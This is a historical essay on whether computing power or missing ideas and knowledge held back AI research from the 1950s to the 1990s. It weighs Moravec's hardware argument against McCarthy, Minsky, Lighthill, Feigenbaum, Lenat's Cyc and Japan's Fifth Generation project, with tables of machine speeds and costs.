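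In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec wrote that the view that existing hardware was sufficient was plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. By his figures, the eye handles 10 million picture points a second. A 1-MIPS computer can execute only one instruction for every ten points, so it could not even look at each point once. McCarthy's claim is much more believable for reasoning than for real-time vision, and his "perhaps" in 1976 suggests that he, too, was less sure about vision.

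McCarthy also proposed a general rule that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers must not understand how to do the task efficiently. But under this rule, every success of brute force is further evidence that ideas are missing, so progress through faster hardware could never count against that view. McCarthy also assumed that people do these tasks with little computation, which Moravec denied.

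McCarthy's opinion about what slowed research down went back to the 1950s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled why he had proposed time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. An AI researcher needs to sit at a terminal, watch the program run and improve it, but spends most of that time "thinking about what the computer has done". Computers were expensive, so it made sense to let other people use the machine in the meantime. Moravec counted time-sharing as a tenfold loss of power for each user, but McCarthy thought the loss mattered little because the slow part of the work was the thinking.

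### Minsky on machines and methods

Minsky endorsed the ideas-first view in 1955 by co-writing the Dartmouth proposal with three others. His later writing was mostly about what intelligent programs should contain. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he agreed with sceptics that a machine which solves a problem by trying things at random for "a million billion trillion years" is not intelligent. He contrasted this with Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver. Users advised the program on which situations were better than others, and it moved towards the better ones, like someone climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards.

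Minsky wrote that a climber using this method can get stuck on a little peak and never reach the summit. The example fits the ideas-first view because a faster computer running the same program only reaches the little peak sooner. The remedies he described were better methods: planning further ahead, restating the problem, or using analogies. More computing power can help a little, since a program can start again from many places and keep the best result, but it may still miss the summit on a large landscape with many peaks.

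In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview recorded in November 2010, Minsky said that in 1956 he and his colleagues had expected machines about as smart as people in perhaps thirty or forty years, and that he still thought this could have happened. By Moravec's figures, the expensive workstations of the mid-1990s, near the end of that period, ran at about 100 MIPS, a millionth of the power of a human brain. Minsky must have thought that human-level intelligence needed much less computing power than Moravec estimated, unless he imagined that better-funded laboratories would have bought far larger machines.

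He blamed the delay on people and institutions. The great laboratories had shrunk, companies would not start projects that took ten years to pay off, and after the 1970s almost none of his students could find professorships. The researchers who remained each backed a single method, such as statistics, simulated evolution or logic, as the way to solve every problem, which he called a disease. He wanted a program with twenty or thirty methods and a higher-level part to choose among them. He did not think AI would happen without a good architecture of this kind.

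Minsky was unimpressed by speed. While IBM was building Watson, a program to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, he remarked that a modern computer could find every rhyme among 20,000 words in a hundredth of a second. But he said no machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on knowing that a string can pull something but not push it. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text by one general method, now answer such questions easily. This counts against his diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much of their success came from computing power and how much from new ideas.

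### The combinatorial explosion

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) also debates a mathematical argument for the ideas-first view. Lighthill, who came from outside AI, had spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. He attributed the field's disappointments to one general cause in particular, that its researchers had not recognized the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many of them had hoped to prove theorems with procedures from mathematical logic that will find a proof of any provable statement, given unlimited time. Lighthill reported that the explosion had defeated these attempts by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

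Suppose a program has 30 choices at every step, roughly as in chess. To look *d* steps ahead, it must examine 30ᵈ sequences. On a computer *S* times as fast, it can look *k* steps further in the same time, where

30ᵏ = *S*, so *k* = log *S* / log 30.

For a thousandfold faster computer, *k* is about 2.03, so a program that could look four steps ahead, through 810,000 sequences, can look six steps ahead, through 729 million. The millionfold increase that Moravec wanted would let the same program look only eight steps ahead. If the answer is twenty steps away, no plausible increase in speed would make blind search practical, because there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years.

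This is a problem for Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions. Researchers did know a brute-force solution for chess and theorem proving, which was to try every possible sequence, but even a computer a million times faster would have been hopelessly slow at running it. For vision, a millionfold increase might have been enough, but nobody knew which operations to apply.

A faster computer can still help with a problem that is only slightly too hard for the current one. In the Computer History Museum interview, McCarthy recalled an early Stanford project on Kalah, a game in which players move stones around a board of pits. On a PDP-1, his group proved that the first player can always win with three stones in each pit. The programs indicated the same result for four, five and six stones, but the computer "was not powerful enough" to prove it.

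### What better search can gain

Lighthill's critics thought he had presented an old problem as a new discovery. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist who wrote the main reply, said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if computers could achieve intelligence through brute-force search. McCarthy (1974), in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, wrote that the field had recognized the problem from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, gave as an example of a heuristic the advice to go first to London when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. The advice is not always right, but it lets a traveller ignore nearly every other road in the country.

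Alpha-beta pruning, which several early AI researchers developed in some form in the 1950s, is a heuristic that shortens a search without changing its result. McCarthy explained it with a chess move that would let the opponent capture your queen. Once you see that reply, you don't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because you already know not to make the move. If a program always examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of sequences from about 30<sup>*d*</sup> to about 2 × 30<sup>*d*/2</sup>, where *d* is the number of steps. At eight steps, it cuts 656 billion sequences to about 1.6 million.

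That saving is equivalent to a computer about 400,000 times as fast, which makes alpha-beta one of the best examples for the ideas-first view. Real programs save less, because they cannot know in advance which moves are best. But pruning also makes extra speed more valuable:

| Increase in speed | Extra steps when examining every sequence | Extra steps with ideal alpha-beta pruning |
|---|---|---|
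| 20 times | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 million times | 4.1 | 8.1 |

In 1974 McCarthy expected that master-level chess would need more than better search. He thought programs would have to recognize the patterns of position and play that people call chess ideas. Moravec reported that three years later a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, running on a computer about twenty times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. By 2007 McCarthy acknowledged that machines costing a few hundred dollars played at master level, mainly by examining hundreds of thousands of positions. He regretted that they relied on computation instead of understanding, but they had reached the level he had expected to require new ideas.

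McCarthy's remaining example was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007. He thought a good program would have to divide the board into parts, analyse each separately and then work out how they affect each other. In 2016 a program beat one of the world's best players by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge whole positions. It needed new methods as well as far more computing power, but the missing idea was not the one McCarthy had identified.

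Many computations are not subject to combinatorial explosion. In Moravec's estimate for vision, the work grows in proportion to the number of points, operations and pictures, so a computer a thousand times as fast can analyse a thousand times as many pictures in the same time. It would cut the time the KL-10 needs for one picture from nine hours to 32 seconds. A learning program can likewise train on a thousand times as many examples.

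Lighthill thought that the combinatorial explosion limited learning. He wrote that a program could learn to recognize words from many speakers only if its vocabulary was very small, such as the ten digits. Later speech programs overcame this limit. But he was right to report that most people who had studied the field did not expect general learning systems with large stores of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century.

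Lighthill also mentioned shortages of computing power. He gave limited machines as one reason researchers kept their robots to chessboards and toy blocks, and noted that Winograd's program had needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about such blocks. But he did not think faster computers would allow the same methods to deal with a much wider world, because the combinatorial explosion would work "violently" against this. Sutherland called this belief "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would go. Sutherland and Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, both asked for a PDP-10 for British researchers, but mainly so that they could run the programs and languages that American laboratories had written.

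Lighthill and his critics disagreed most about what the use of heuristics meant. Lighthill found that programs did well only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem, and he cited DENDRAL's analysis of molecules as an excellent example. He considered this a serious setback for AI because the intelligence came from the programmers. Sutherland answered that one purpose of AI research was to find out how to put such knowledge into a program.

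## The view that knowledge was missing: Feigenbaum, Lenat and Cyc

Lighthill saw DENDRAL's reliance on chemists' knowledge as a setback for AI. Feigenbaum, who had led the program's development, concluded instead that supplying such knowledge was the main task of AI research. Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this conclusion into a general theory in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) and expanded the theory in 1991. Their knowledge principle is that a program performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". By knowledge they meant facts as well as the methods and rules of thumb that specialists use.

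General search methods apply to every problem, so they do little to narrow the search for a solution to a particular one. Specific knowledge can make most of that search unnecessary. Finding an answer the first time may take a long search, but storing it for later use takes very little effort.

### From 43 million molecules to one

For a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many possible structures DENDRAL still had to consider as chemists' knowledge went in:

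| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading the mass spectrum, which gives the weights of the molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which reveals the surroundings of individual atoms | 1 |

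Feigenbaum and Lenat supposed that someone might build a computer with 43 million processors by 1995, which could have made the blind search 43 million times faster. But in 1965 a programmer could already talk to chemists and write down what they knew. The table slightly overstates what the rules achieved, because they could not have made the last and largest reduction, which eliminated the final million structures, without new NMR data from the sample.

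The reasoning procedure in an expert system could be very simple. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe wrote at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, used backward chaining. It started from a possible conclusion, such as that a certain bacterium was the cause, found every rule that could support it, and checked the conditions of those rules. If it could not yet tell whether a condition held, it looked for rules that would establish it, and so on back to facts that a doctor could type in. Nothing in this procedure was specific to medicine. When the program made a mistake, a specialist could read the chain of rules behind it and correct or add a rule without changing the procedure.

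Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that for many useful tasks, 50 to 1,000 rules would bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner. Doubling the number of rules would take it most of the way to the level of the best experts.

### Why faster chips would not help

If Lenat and Feigenbaum were right, the bottleneck was the labour of writing knowledge down. A faster computer runs the existing rules faster, but someone still has to interview the experts, write the missing rules and test them. A better reasoning algorithm does not remove this work either. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that intelligent behaviour required no "sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure". This contradicts McCarthy's view that AI still needed breakthroughs from people like Einstein.

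Like Lighthill, Feigenbaum and Lenat argued that faster hardware helps little against the combinatorial explosion. They thought knowledge could slow the explosion by reducing the number of options at each step. They also argued that many tasks consist of stages that must be done in sequence. For example, a million people could not find a cure for cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its results determine which experiments to do next.

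They made an exception for tasks with a fixed standard of performance, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time. They wrote that a large enough increase in speed "really could solve the problem" for these tasks. Moravec took much of his evidence from tasks of this kind, while Hanson pointed out that many researchers had deliberately chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge. The two sides therefore agreed more about chess and speech than their general statements suggest.

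Lenat's own experience had convinced him that the obstacle was missing knowledge, not computing time. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprises and then stopped producing them. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, and it ran for several thousand hours on half a dozen subjects. Lenat had expected processor time to ultimately limit Eurisko, but he concluded that it lacked the ordinary knowledge of the world that people use to find analogies and judge new ideas.

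Eurisko is weaker evidence against Moravec than its 3,000 hours of running time suggest. A 1-MIPS machine would execute about 11 trillion instructions in that time. By Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion a second, a human brain does that much in a tenth of a second. Lenat saw that running Eurisko somewhat longer did not help, but that does not show what a program with a million times as much computation might have learned.

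### A million pieces of common sense

Expert systems failed abruptly outside their subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. An engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit, by contrast, can fall back on general electronics, on experience with other machines, or on turning the circuit off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a remedy they called the breadth hypothesis, which holds that to cope with unexpected situations, a program needs increasingly general knowledge to fall back on and knowledge of distant subjects from which to draw analogies.

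People take much of this knowledge for granted when they use language. The grammar of "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" leaves it unclear who was flying. To work that out, a reader has to know something about statues, aeroplanes and how far away people can see large objects. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that language researchers had in a sense solved the problem of understanding, except that each new page of text required more such knowledge.

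They estimated that people share about a million pieces of this knowledge. One calculation multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, giving 900,000. Another, from Minsky, multiplied four new memories an hour by the 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21, giving 800,000. They noted that counting the brain's connections would give much larger numbers, but set those aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

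They argued that a program could not collect this knowledge for itself at first, because how fast it learns depends on how much it already contains. People would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand, which they expected to take a decade, about 200 person-years and $50 million. Lenat's estimate for an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge was ten times as high, at 2,000 person-years. With that first body of knowledge entered, the program would learn faster by reading, and by the end of a second decade it would have human breadth and depth of knowledge. Finally, it would make discoveries of its own.

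McCarthy agreed that programs needed common sense but doubted that adding rules was enough. In a letter to Lenat and Feigenbaum about a draft of the paper, McCarthy (1987) wrote that researchers had always accepted the need for specialized knowledge. He pointed out that MYCIN had no representation of events happening in time and did not contain the fact that bacteria are organisms. He guessed that adding such knowledge would require a new foundation for the program, not just more rules, though the existing medical rules might still be usable. If he was right, knowledge engineers would still depend on the kind of new ideas that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought unnecessary.

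### Skills that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, denied that people could write down most of what they know. He argued that much expertise is know-how rather than a collection of facts and rules. A beginning driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule. If asked for rules, the experienced driver will recall the ones learned as a beginner, and a program that follows them will drive like a beginner.

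Dreyfus also thought that adding facts could not produce common sense. A program with a million facts needs a way to tell which ones matter in a given situation. If it uses rules for this, it needs further rules to determine when those apply, and so on. In his view, people avoid this regress because their bodies and habits already fit them to familiar situations.

In the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), Denny Brown, who had worked at an expert-systems company, described how people learn to sort newborn chicks by sex. The expert cannot explain how to do it, so the trainee guesses and the expert says whether each guess was right, until the trainee can do it too. An interviewer could not extract rules from either of them.

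Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that their principle might not apply to perception and movement. They planned to describe these in enough detail for a program to reason about people who see and move. A program that cannot drive might still correctly infer that a driver going uphill will change gear. But the success of DENDRAL and MYCIN shows that people can state some kinds of expertise as rules. Dreyfus's objection is much stronger for skills like sorting chicks than for chemistry, and common sense includes both kinds of knowledge.

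### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat began building his million-piece collection, called Cyc, in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, but mainly entered what the writers had assumed their readers already knew. If a sentence mentioned using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they would enter that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. In his progress report *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gave further examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

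By then Cyc contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them, which had taken about 100 person-years of work. In Cyc's original format, each concept was a form with slots to fill in. Around 1990 the team had to replace this format with a more expressive logical language and re-enter much of the material. McCarthy had expected that MYCIN's foundation would also have to be changed.

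The final system was far larger than planned. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is four times the money and ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted in 1987 for the manual-entry stage. At 2,000 working hours a year, each statement took an average of about 12 minutes up to 1995 and about 8 minutes over the whole forty years. Entry became faster in the later years, but Cyc never began the self-sustaining growth that was supposed to follow once it could learn by reading.

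Cyc did have practical uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company set up to sell the technology worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient. This was useful, but it resembles what good expert systems and databases already did. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

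One of Cyc's difficulties was search. Stephen Wolfram thought Lenat had at first seen finding correct inferences as the main problem (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). Each piece of knowledge in DENDRAL ruled out candidates, but each statement added to Cyc also gave the program something to combine with every other statement. A million statements allow up to a trillion pairs, which a program testing a million pairs a second could go through in under twelve days. Thirty million statements allow up to 900 trillion pairs, which would take more than 28 years. Lenat's company eventually abandoned its general problem solver because it was too slow, and relied on more than a thousand specialized reasoning programs. Adding knowledge had therefore created a new need for speed, which his team met mainly with better methods.

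### Japan's inference machines

While Lenat's team was collecting knowledge, engineers in Japan were building computers to reason with knowledge. The Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, described "logical inference using knowledgebases" in *Aim of the Project* as the central function of future computing. The engineers therefore measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is roughly one application of a rule, such as concluding from "all bacteria are organisms" that a particular bacterium is an organism.

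The hardware was a success. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated the speed of the project's first personal machine at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, and the target for the final system was 100 million. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, found that the engineers had met this target by running many processors in parallel, with speed in some cases rising almost in proportion to the number of processors. AIST's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* records that the largest machine had up to 512 processors. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, also judged that the project had exceeded its target, but warned that the LIPS achieved might not be quite "the original LIPS".

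Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, gave the final speed as 150 million LIPS, at least 5,000 times that of the first machine. But the project's applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the computer manufacturers lost interest, partly because the machines used a programming language outside the mainstream. In a New York Times story from June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said it faced criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

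McCarthy had predicted this combination of results nine years earlier. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had published a book forecasting substantial success for the project and urging the United States to compete. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) had "little doubt" that the Japanese would build their parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. He was much less hopeful about common-sense reasoning, which he thought required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked about work on common-sense reasoning, he was told that "no-one" was doing it.

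The combinatorial explosion helps to explain the result, because with ten options at every step, a machine 5,000 times as fast can search fewer than four steps further ahead. The result is also consistent with Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters more than the speed of inference. Outside the project, Japanese companies profited from expert systems. In 1994 the Stanford University News Service reported that one of them, Sekisui, estimated its savings at about $8 million a year.

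### Duch's objection and Moravec's reply

In the 1998 discussion that Hanson opened, Duch cited the Fifth Generation project as evidence against Moravec. He wrote that the project had emphasized how many LIPS (logical inferences per second) its machines would provide, and that "not much came out of it". He doubted that speed and memory would solve the classical problems of AI, such as representing complex knowledge, time and space, and building knowledge bases as large as Cyc's.

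Moravec did not discuss the Japanese machines, but he meant his reply about the mouse's brain to show that scale was "much more important than most in the AI community thought", which suggests that the Fifth Generation machines were still much too small. Engineers at the time estimated that a conventional computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for one inference. At that rate, 150 million LIPS equals 15,000 to 150,000 MIPS. Moravec's estimate for the human brain was roughly 700 to 7,000 times higher.

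That is a fair defence of the claim that AI needed more power, but it does not fully answer Duch. The Japanese machines were also 750 to 7,500 times as fast as the 20-MIPS workstation on Moravec's desk in 1992. If power set the pace of AI in general, such an increase should have produced some visible advance in reasoning. Moravec could have given a better answer by repeating what he had already told Hanson, that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to achieve intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". On this view, the Fifth Generation project sped up the wrong kind of computation. Its failure counts against faster logical inference, but not against using the same power for vision or learning from examples.

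### How much there is to know

Moravec had also told Hanson that human intelligence requires terabytes of knowledge. If each of Cyc's 30 million rules takes up 100 bytes, they fill 3 gigabytes, and a terabyte is about 330 times as much. At the rate Lenat's team worked, writing a terabyte of rules by hand would take more than 600,000 person-years. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one general rule can replace many separate memories. Even so, if people know nearly as much as Moravec supposed, no realistic budget could have paid for entering the necessary knowledge by hand.

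Cyc is therefore strong evidence against hand-entered rules as a route to general intelligence, at least on the scale that anyone has tried. It is much weaker evidence against the knowledge principle, because programs can acquire knowledge in other ways, and large language models later absorbed a great deal of it from text. At the 2018 meeting, Feigenbaum compared taking knowledge from experts with learning it from data. His group had wanted a "gold bar" from each expert, with all the rules of good judgement in one package. It had built a program for diagnosing lung disease from about 400 rules and 215 cases that a doctor had explained. Newer learning programs instead used "gold dust", perhaps 100,000 labelled examples, and "a tremendous amount of computer power".

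If learning programs can gather knowledge, a shortage of knowledge is partly a shortage of computing power, as Moravec's argument would imply. But these programs also need examples. Reid Smith, another veteran of expert systems, asked Feigenbaum whether he had ever seen enough labelled cases in the early days to make such learning work. Feigenbaum said no, adding that there had been no worldwide network on which people shared everything.

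## Did research machines stay near one MIPS?

Moravec's explanation of the stagnation depends on the claim that the speed available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. He also supplied most of the data for checking it. His 1998 paper ends with a table of the price, memory and speed of more than a hundred computers.

AI researchers did most of their work in the 1970s on the PDP-10, made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC, or Digital). Digital sold successive versions built around the KA-10, KI-10 and KL-10 processors. Its handbook for salespeople, *TOPS-10/20 Sales Training Student Guide*, lists their speeds as 0.38, 0.72 and 1.8 MIPS and their prices as about the same. A 1978 trade report, *DECsystem-10*, describes the PDP-10 as twice as fast as its predecessor, the PDP-6, which implies that the PDP-6 ran at about 0.19 MIPS.

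| Machine | Year | Price | Memory (megabytes) | MIPS (Moravec) | MIPS (manufacturer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $2 million | 0.035 | 0.054 | |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | $3 million | 0.14 | 0.33 | |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | $150,000 | 0.018 | 0.12 | |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | $300,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 (implied) |
| PDP-10 (KA-10) | 1968 | $500,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| PDP-10 (KL-10) | 1975 | $500,000 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
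| VAX-11/780 | 1977 | $200,000 | 8 | 1.0 | |
| Sun-3 | 1986 | $10,000 | 4 | 2.05 | |
| Sun-4 | 1987 | $10,000 | 16 | 1.87 | 10 |
| SPARCstation 2 | On Moravec's desk in 1992 | Not listed | Not listed | 20 | |

Moravec listed no Lisp machines. These were single-user computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured. Companies began selling them in the early 1980s for several times the price of a Sun-3. A MIPS figure would understate their speed because their hardware checked data types while doing arithmetic, whereas an ordinary computer needed extra instructions for those checks.

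### Two plateaus and a step

Moravec wrote that the IBM 704, the PDP-1 and the PDP-6 each provided "a good fraction" of a MIPS, but in his own table the fractions are about a twentieth, an eighth and a sixth. He put the PDP-10 at "just under 1 MIPS", but Digital's figure is less than half that.

The two versions of the PDP-10 also differed more than Moravec suggested. His round figures, just under 1 MIPS for the older machine and 1.5 for the newer KL-10, imply a factor of little more than one and a half. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* put the factor at five. Digital's salespeople learned that it was "almost five", and a company timeline from Digital (1997) gives four. McCarthy was about right, and most of the discrepancy arises because Moravec rated the older machine too highly. Computer History Wiki's *KA10* gives that machine's speed as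 roughly three microseconds per instruction, or 0.33 MIPS.

Disagreements of this size are normal for MIPS. In the discussion that Hanson opened, Moravec said he took his figures for recent machines from several benchmark suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. One of them, SPEC92, rates every computer against a VAX-11/780, so his later figures are in effect multiples of a VAX. With any of the corrections, a typical AI machine from 1968 to 1986 still falls between 0.3 and 2.5 MIPS, so Moravec's claim holds for those years as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

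Within that range, speed rose substantially only once, with little change before or after. A group that used an IBM 7090 in 1960 and a KA-10 in 1970 gained almost no speed. The KL-10 of 1975 was five times as fast, for the laboratories that could get one. The typical machine then stopped improving again, and the Sun-3 of 1986 was no faster than the KL-10.

Moravec dated the end of the freeze to 1990, but his data suggest that it came two or three years earlier. Elsewhere in the same paper he wrote that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS "at the close of the 1980s". The ordinary desktop computers he listed for 1988 ran at about 3 or 4 MIPS, and all ten machines he listed for 1990 ran at 10 or more. He listed the Sun-4 as slower than the Sun-3 it replaced, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Sun sold it as a 10-MIPS machine. Laboratories keep computers for years, though, so many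 researchers probably still had a 2-MIPS workstation in 1990.

### Where the improvement went

Moravec contrasted the freeze with a hundred-thousandfold growth in "general computer power". That growth is in speed per dollar. In his table, $1,000 at 1997 prices bought 0.000023 MIPS with an IBM 7090 and about 3.5 MIPS with a good personal computer of 1990, 150,000 times as much.

The fastest machines improved much less. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 was 2,500 times as fast as the 7090 and cost about the same after inflation ($14.5 million against $14.2 million). An AI laboratory that had kept buying computers of that class would have ended up with machines a few thousand times as fast. That is still far more than any laboratory gained, but it is a fairer measure of what AI researchers missed.

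Moravec was right that most of the improvement went into making computers cheaper. Between the PDP-6 and the Sun-3, speed per dollar rose about 1,200-fold after inflation, because the price of a machine fell a hundredfold and its speed rose twelvefold. But he exaggerated how expensive the early machines were. He wrote in *Power and Presence* that researchers of the mid-1960s had access to $10 million supercomputers. The PDP-6 cost $300,000, and Bell, Kotok and colleagues (1977) recalled in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* that this was the most its makers thought they could charge.

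Bell and Kotok helped design the PDP-6, with advice from users including McCarthy and Minsky. By Moravec's figures, it had half the speed of a 7090 and cost a tenth as much. In return for the lower speed, researchers got a computer they could use from a terminal, with instructions well suited to Lisp. McCarthy had always thought interaction mattered more to AI research than speed, so a shortage of money was only part of the reason the field settled for medium-sized machines.

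### A share of the machine

Until workstations arrived in the 1980s, many people used each of these computers at once. Bell and colleagues describe how the PDP-6's first operating system divided the processor's time among jobs. Fifty or sixty times a second, a clock signal interrupted the processor so that the system could check which jobs were ready to run. A job waiting for its user to type was not ready. Each ready job could run for half a second before the next one had its turn.

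With ten jobs ready, each ran for half a second and then waited four and a half seconds, so a KA-10 executed an average of 38,000 instructions a second for each job. Later versions of the system gave priority to people who were typing and put long calculations in the slowest queue. This made it pleasant to edit a program, but not to run a large one during the day.

A Sun-3 gave one person 2.05 MIPS all day, over fifty times as much as a tenth of a KA-10. Researchers who worked office hours saw hardly any freeze, because the speed available to them doubled about every three years between the late 1960s and 1986. The flat line on Moravec's chart describes researchers who could work at night, when one person could have nearly the whole PDP-10. The Sun-3 was only about five times as fast as that.

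### Memory and addresses

A slow program can run overnight, but one that does not fit into memory has to be redesigned or abandoned. The smallest usable PDP-6 had a memory of 16,384 words of 36 bits each, or about 74,000 bytes. The operating system took up nearly 6,000 words and the Fortran compiler another 9,000. By the time of the KL-10, the operating system alone needed 90,000 words.

Buying more memory only partly solved the problem. PDP-10 programs referred to memory with 18-bit addresses, so each could use at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words, or about 1.2 million bytes. Digital told its salespeople that a KL-10 could have up to 16 times that much memory. The extra memory let more people use the machine at once but did not raise the limit for a single program. In the early 1970s, programmers at Stanford's AI laboratory changed the operating system so that several programs could share data and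 work together as one larger program. Later KL-10s had 23-bit addresses, according to Computer History Wiki.

This limit affected both reasoning and vision programs. Lisp stores information in cells made of two addresses, and on the PDP-10 one cell exactly filled a word. If each fact took ten cells, the whole address space could hold about 26,000 facts, leaving no room for a program to use them. Cyc's million statements would have needed nearly forty times that space. A single million-point picture nearly filled the address space, so a stereoscopic vision program could not hold both of its pictures at once.

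Memory grew 57-fold from the PDP-6 to the Sun-3, while speed grew twelvefold, and the Sun-3's owner did not have to share that memory. The VAX was slower than a KL-10, but it had 32-bit addresses, enough for 4 billion bytes. A laboratory that replaced a KL-10 with a VAX would appear to have gone backwards on Moravec's chart, although its programs could now be many times larger.

Symbolic AI probably benefited most from the larger memories, because its programs consisted largely of stored facts and rules. The expert systems of the 1980s were useful commercial products, but the extra memory did not give them common sense. This is some evidence against blaming the hardware for the failures of symbolic AI. The evidence is weaker for vision, because vision programs depended on speed more than most, and the later machines were short of speed. By Moravec's rule of one megabyte per MIPS, the PDP-6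 had too little memory for its speed, while the KL-10 and the Sun-3 had about twice as much as they needed and the VAX had eight times as much.

### The typical machine and the best one

Hanson had asked whether Moravec's claim was about the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that anyone in the field could use. The caption to a later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, refers to "the power available to individual AI programs", which could mean either. Moravec replied to Hanson that hardly anyone in AI had had a supercomputer, outside a few areas such as chess. Nearly all supercomputers were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. Even the national weather service had to settle for cheaper machines.

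Moravec again gave lack of money as the main reason. He wrote that "the few millions" spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep.

For the 1980s this is wrong. US federal spending on AI was $106 million in 1984 alone, by the National Research Council's count, and a Cray-2 cost $10 million. Money was a better excuse in the 1960s, but a supercomputer would also have been a better purchase then:

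| Year | Supercomputer | What the same money bought in ordinary AI machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | One CDC 6600: 8.8 MIPS for $5 million | 17 PDP-6s: 2.8 MIPS in total |
| 1985–86 | One Cray-2: 824 MIPS for $10 million | 1,000 Sun-3s: 2,050 MIPS in total |

In 1964 a single fast machine provided three times as much computation as a roomful of slow ones. By the mid-1980s the slow machines provided more in total, and a thousand people could use them. A funder could still have bought a Cray to run one program 400 times faster, but the other users would have gone without computers.

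Some researchers wanted faster machines than they could afford. Bell and colleagues report that a group at Carnegie Mellon proposed a computer with 16 to 32 PDP-10-type processors and 16 million words of memory. It would have run at more than 50 MIPS, about 130 times as fast as a KA-10. The university built only a prototype, with 16 much smaller processors.

### Special-purpose supercomputers

The largest attempt to give AI researchers more computing power was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s, which paid for several new kinds of parallel computer. One was Carnegie Mellon's Warp, a row of ten processors with a combined peak of 100 million FLOPS. By the late 1980s researchers there used it to run the vision programs of a self-driving vehicle, so at least one group at Moravec's university had far more than 1 MIPS before 1990. Companies were another exception. IBM's speech researchers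 could use the firm's mainframes, and the 370/168 of 1974 ran at nearly 9 MIPS.

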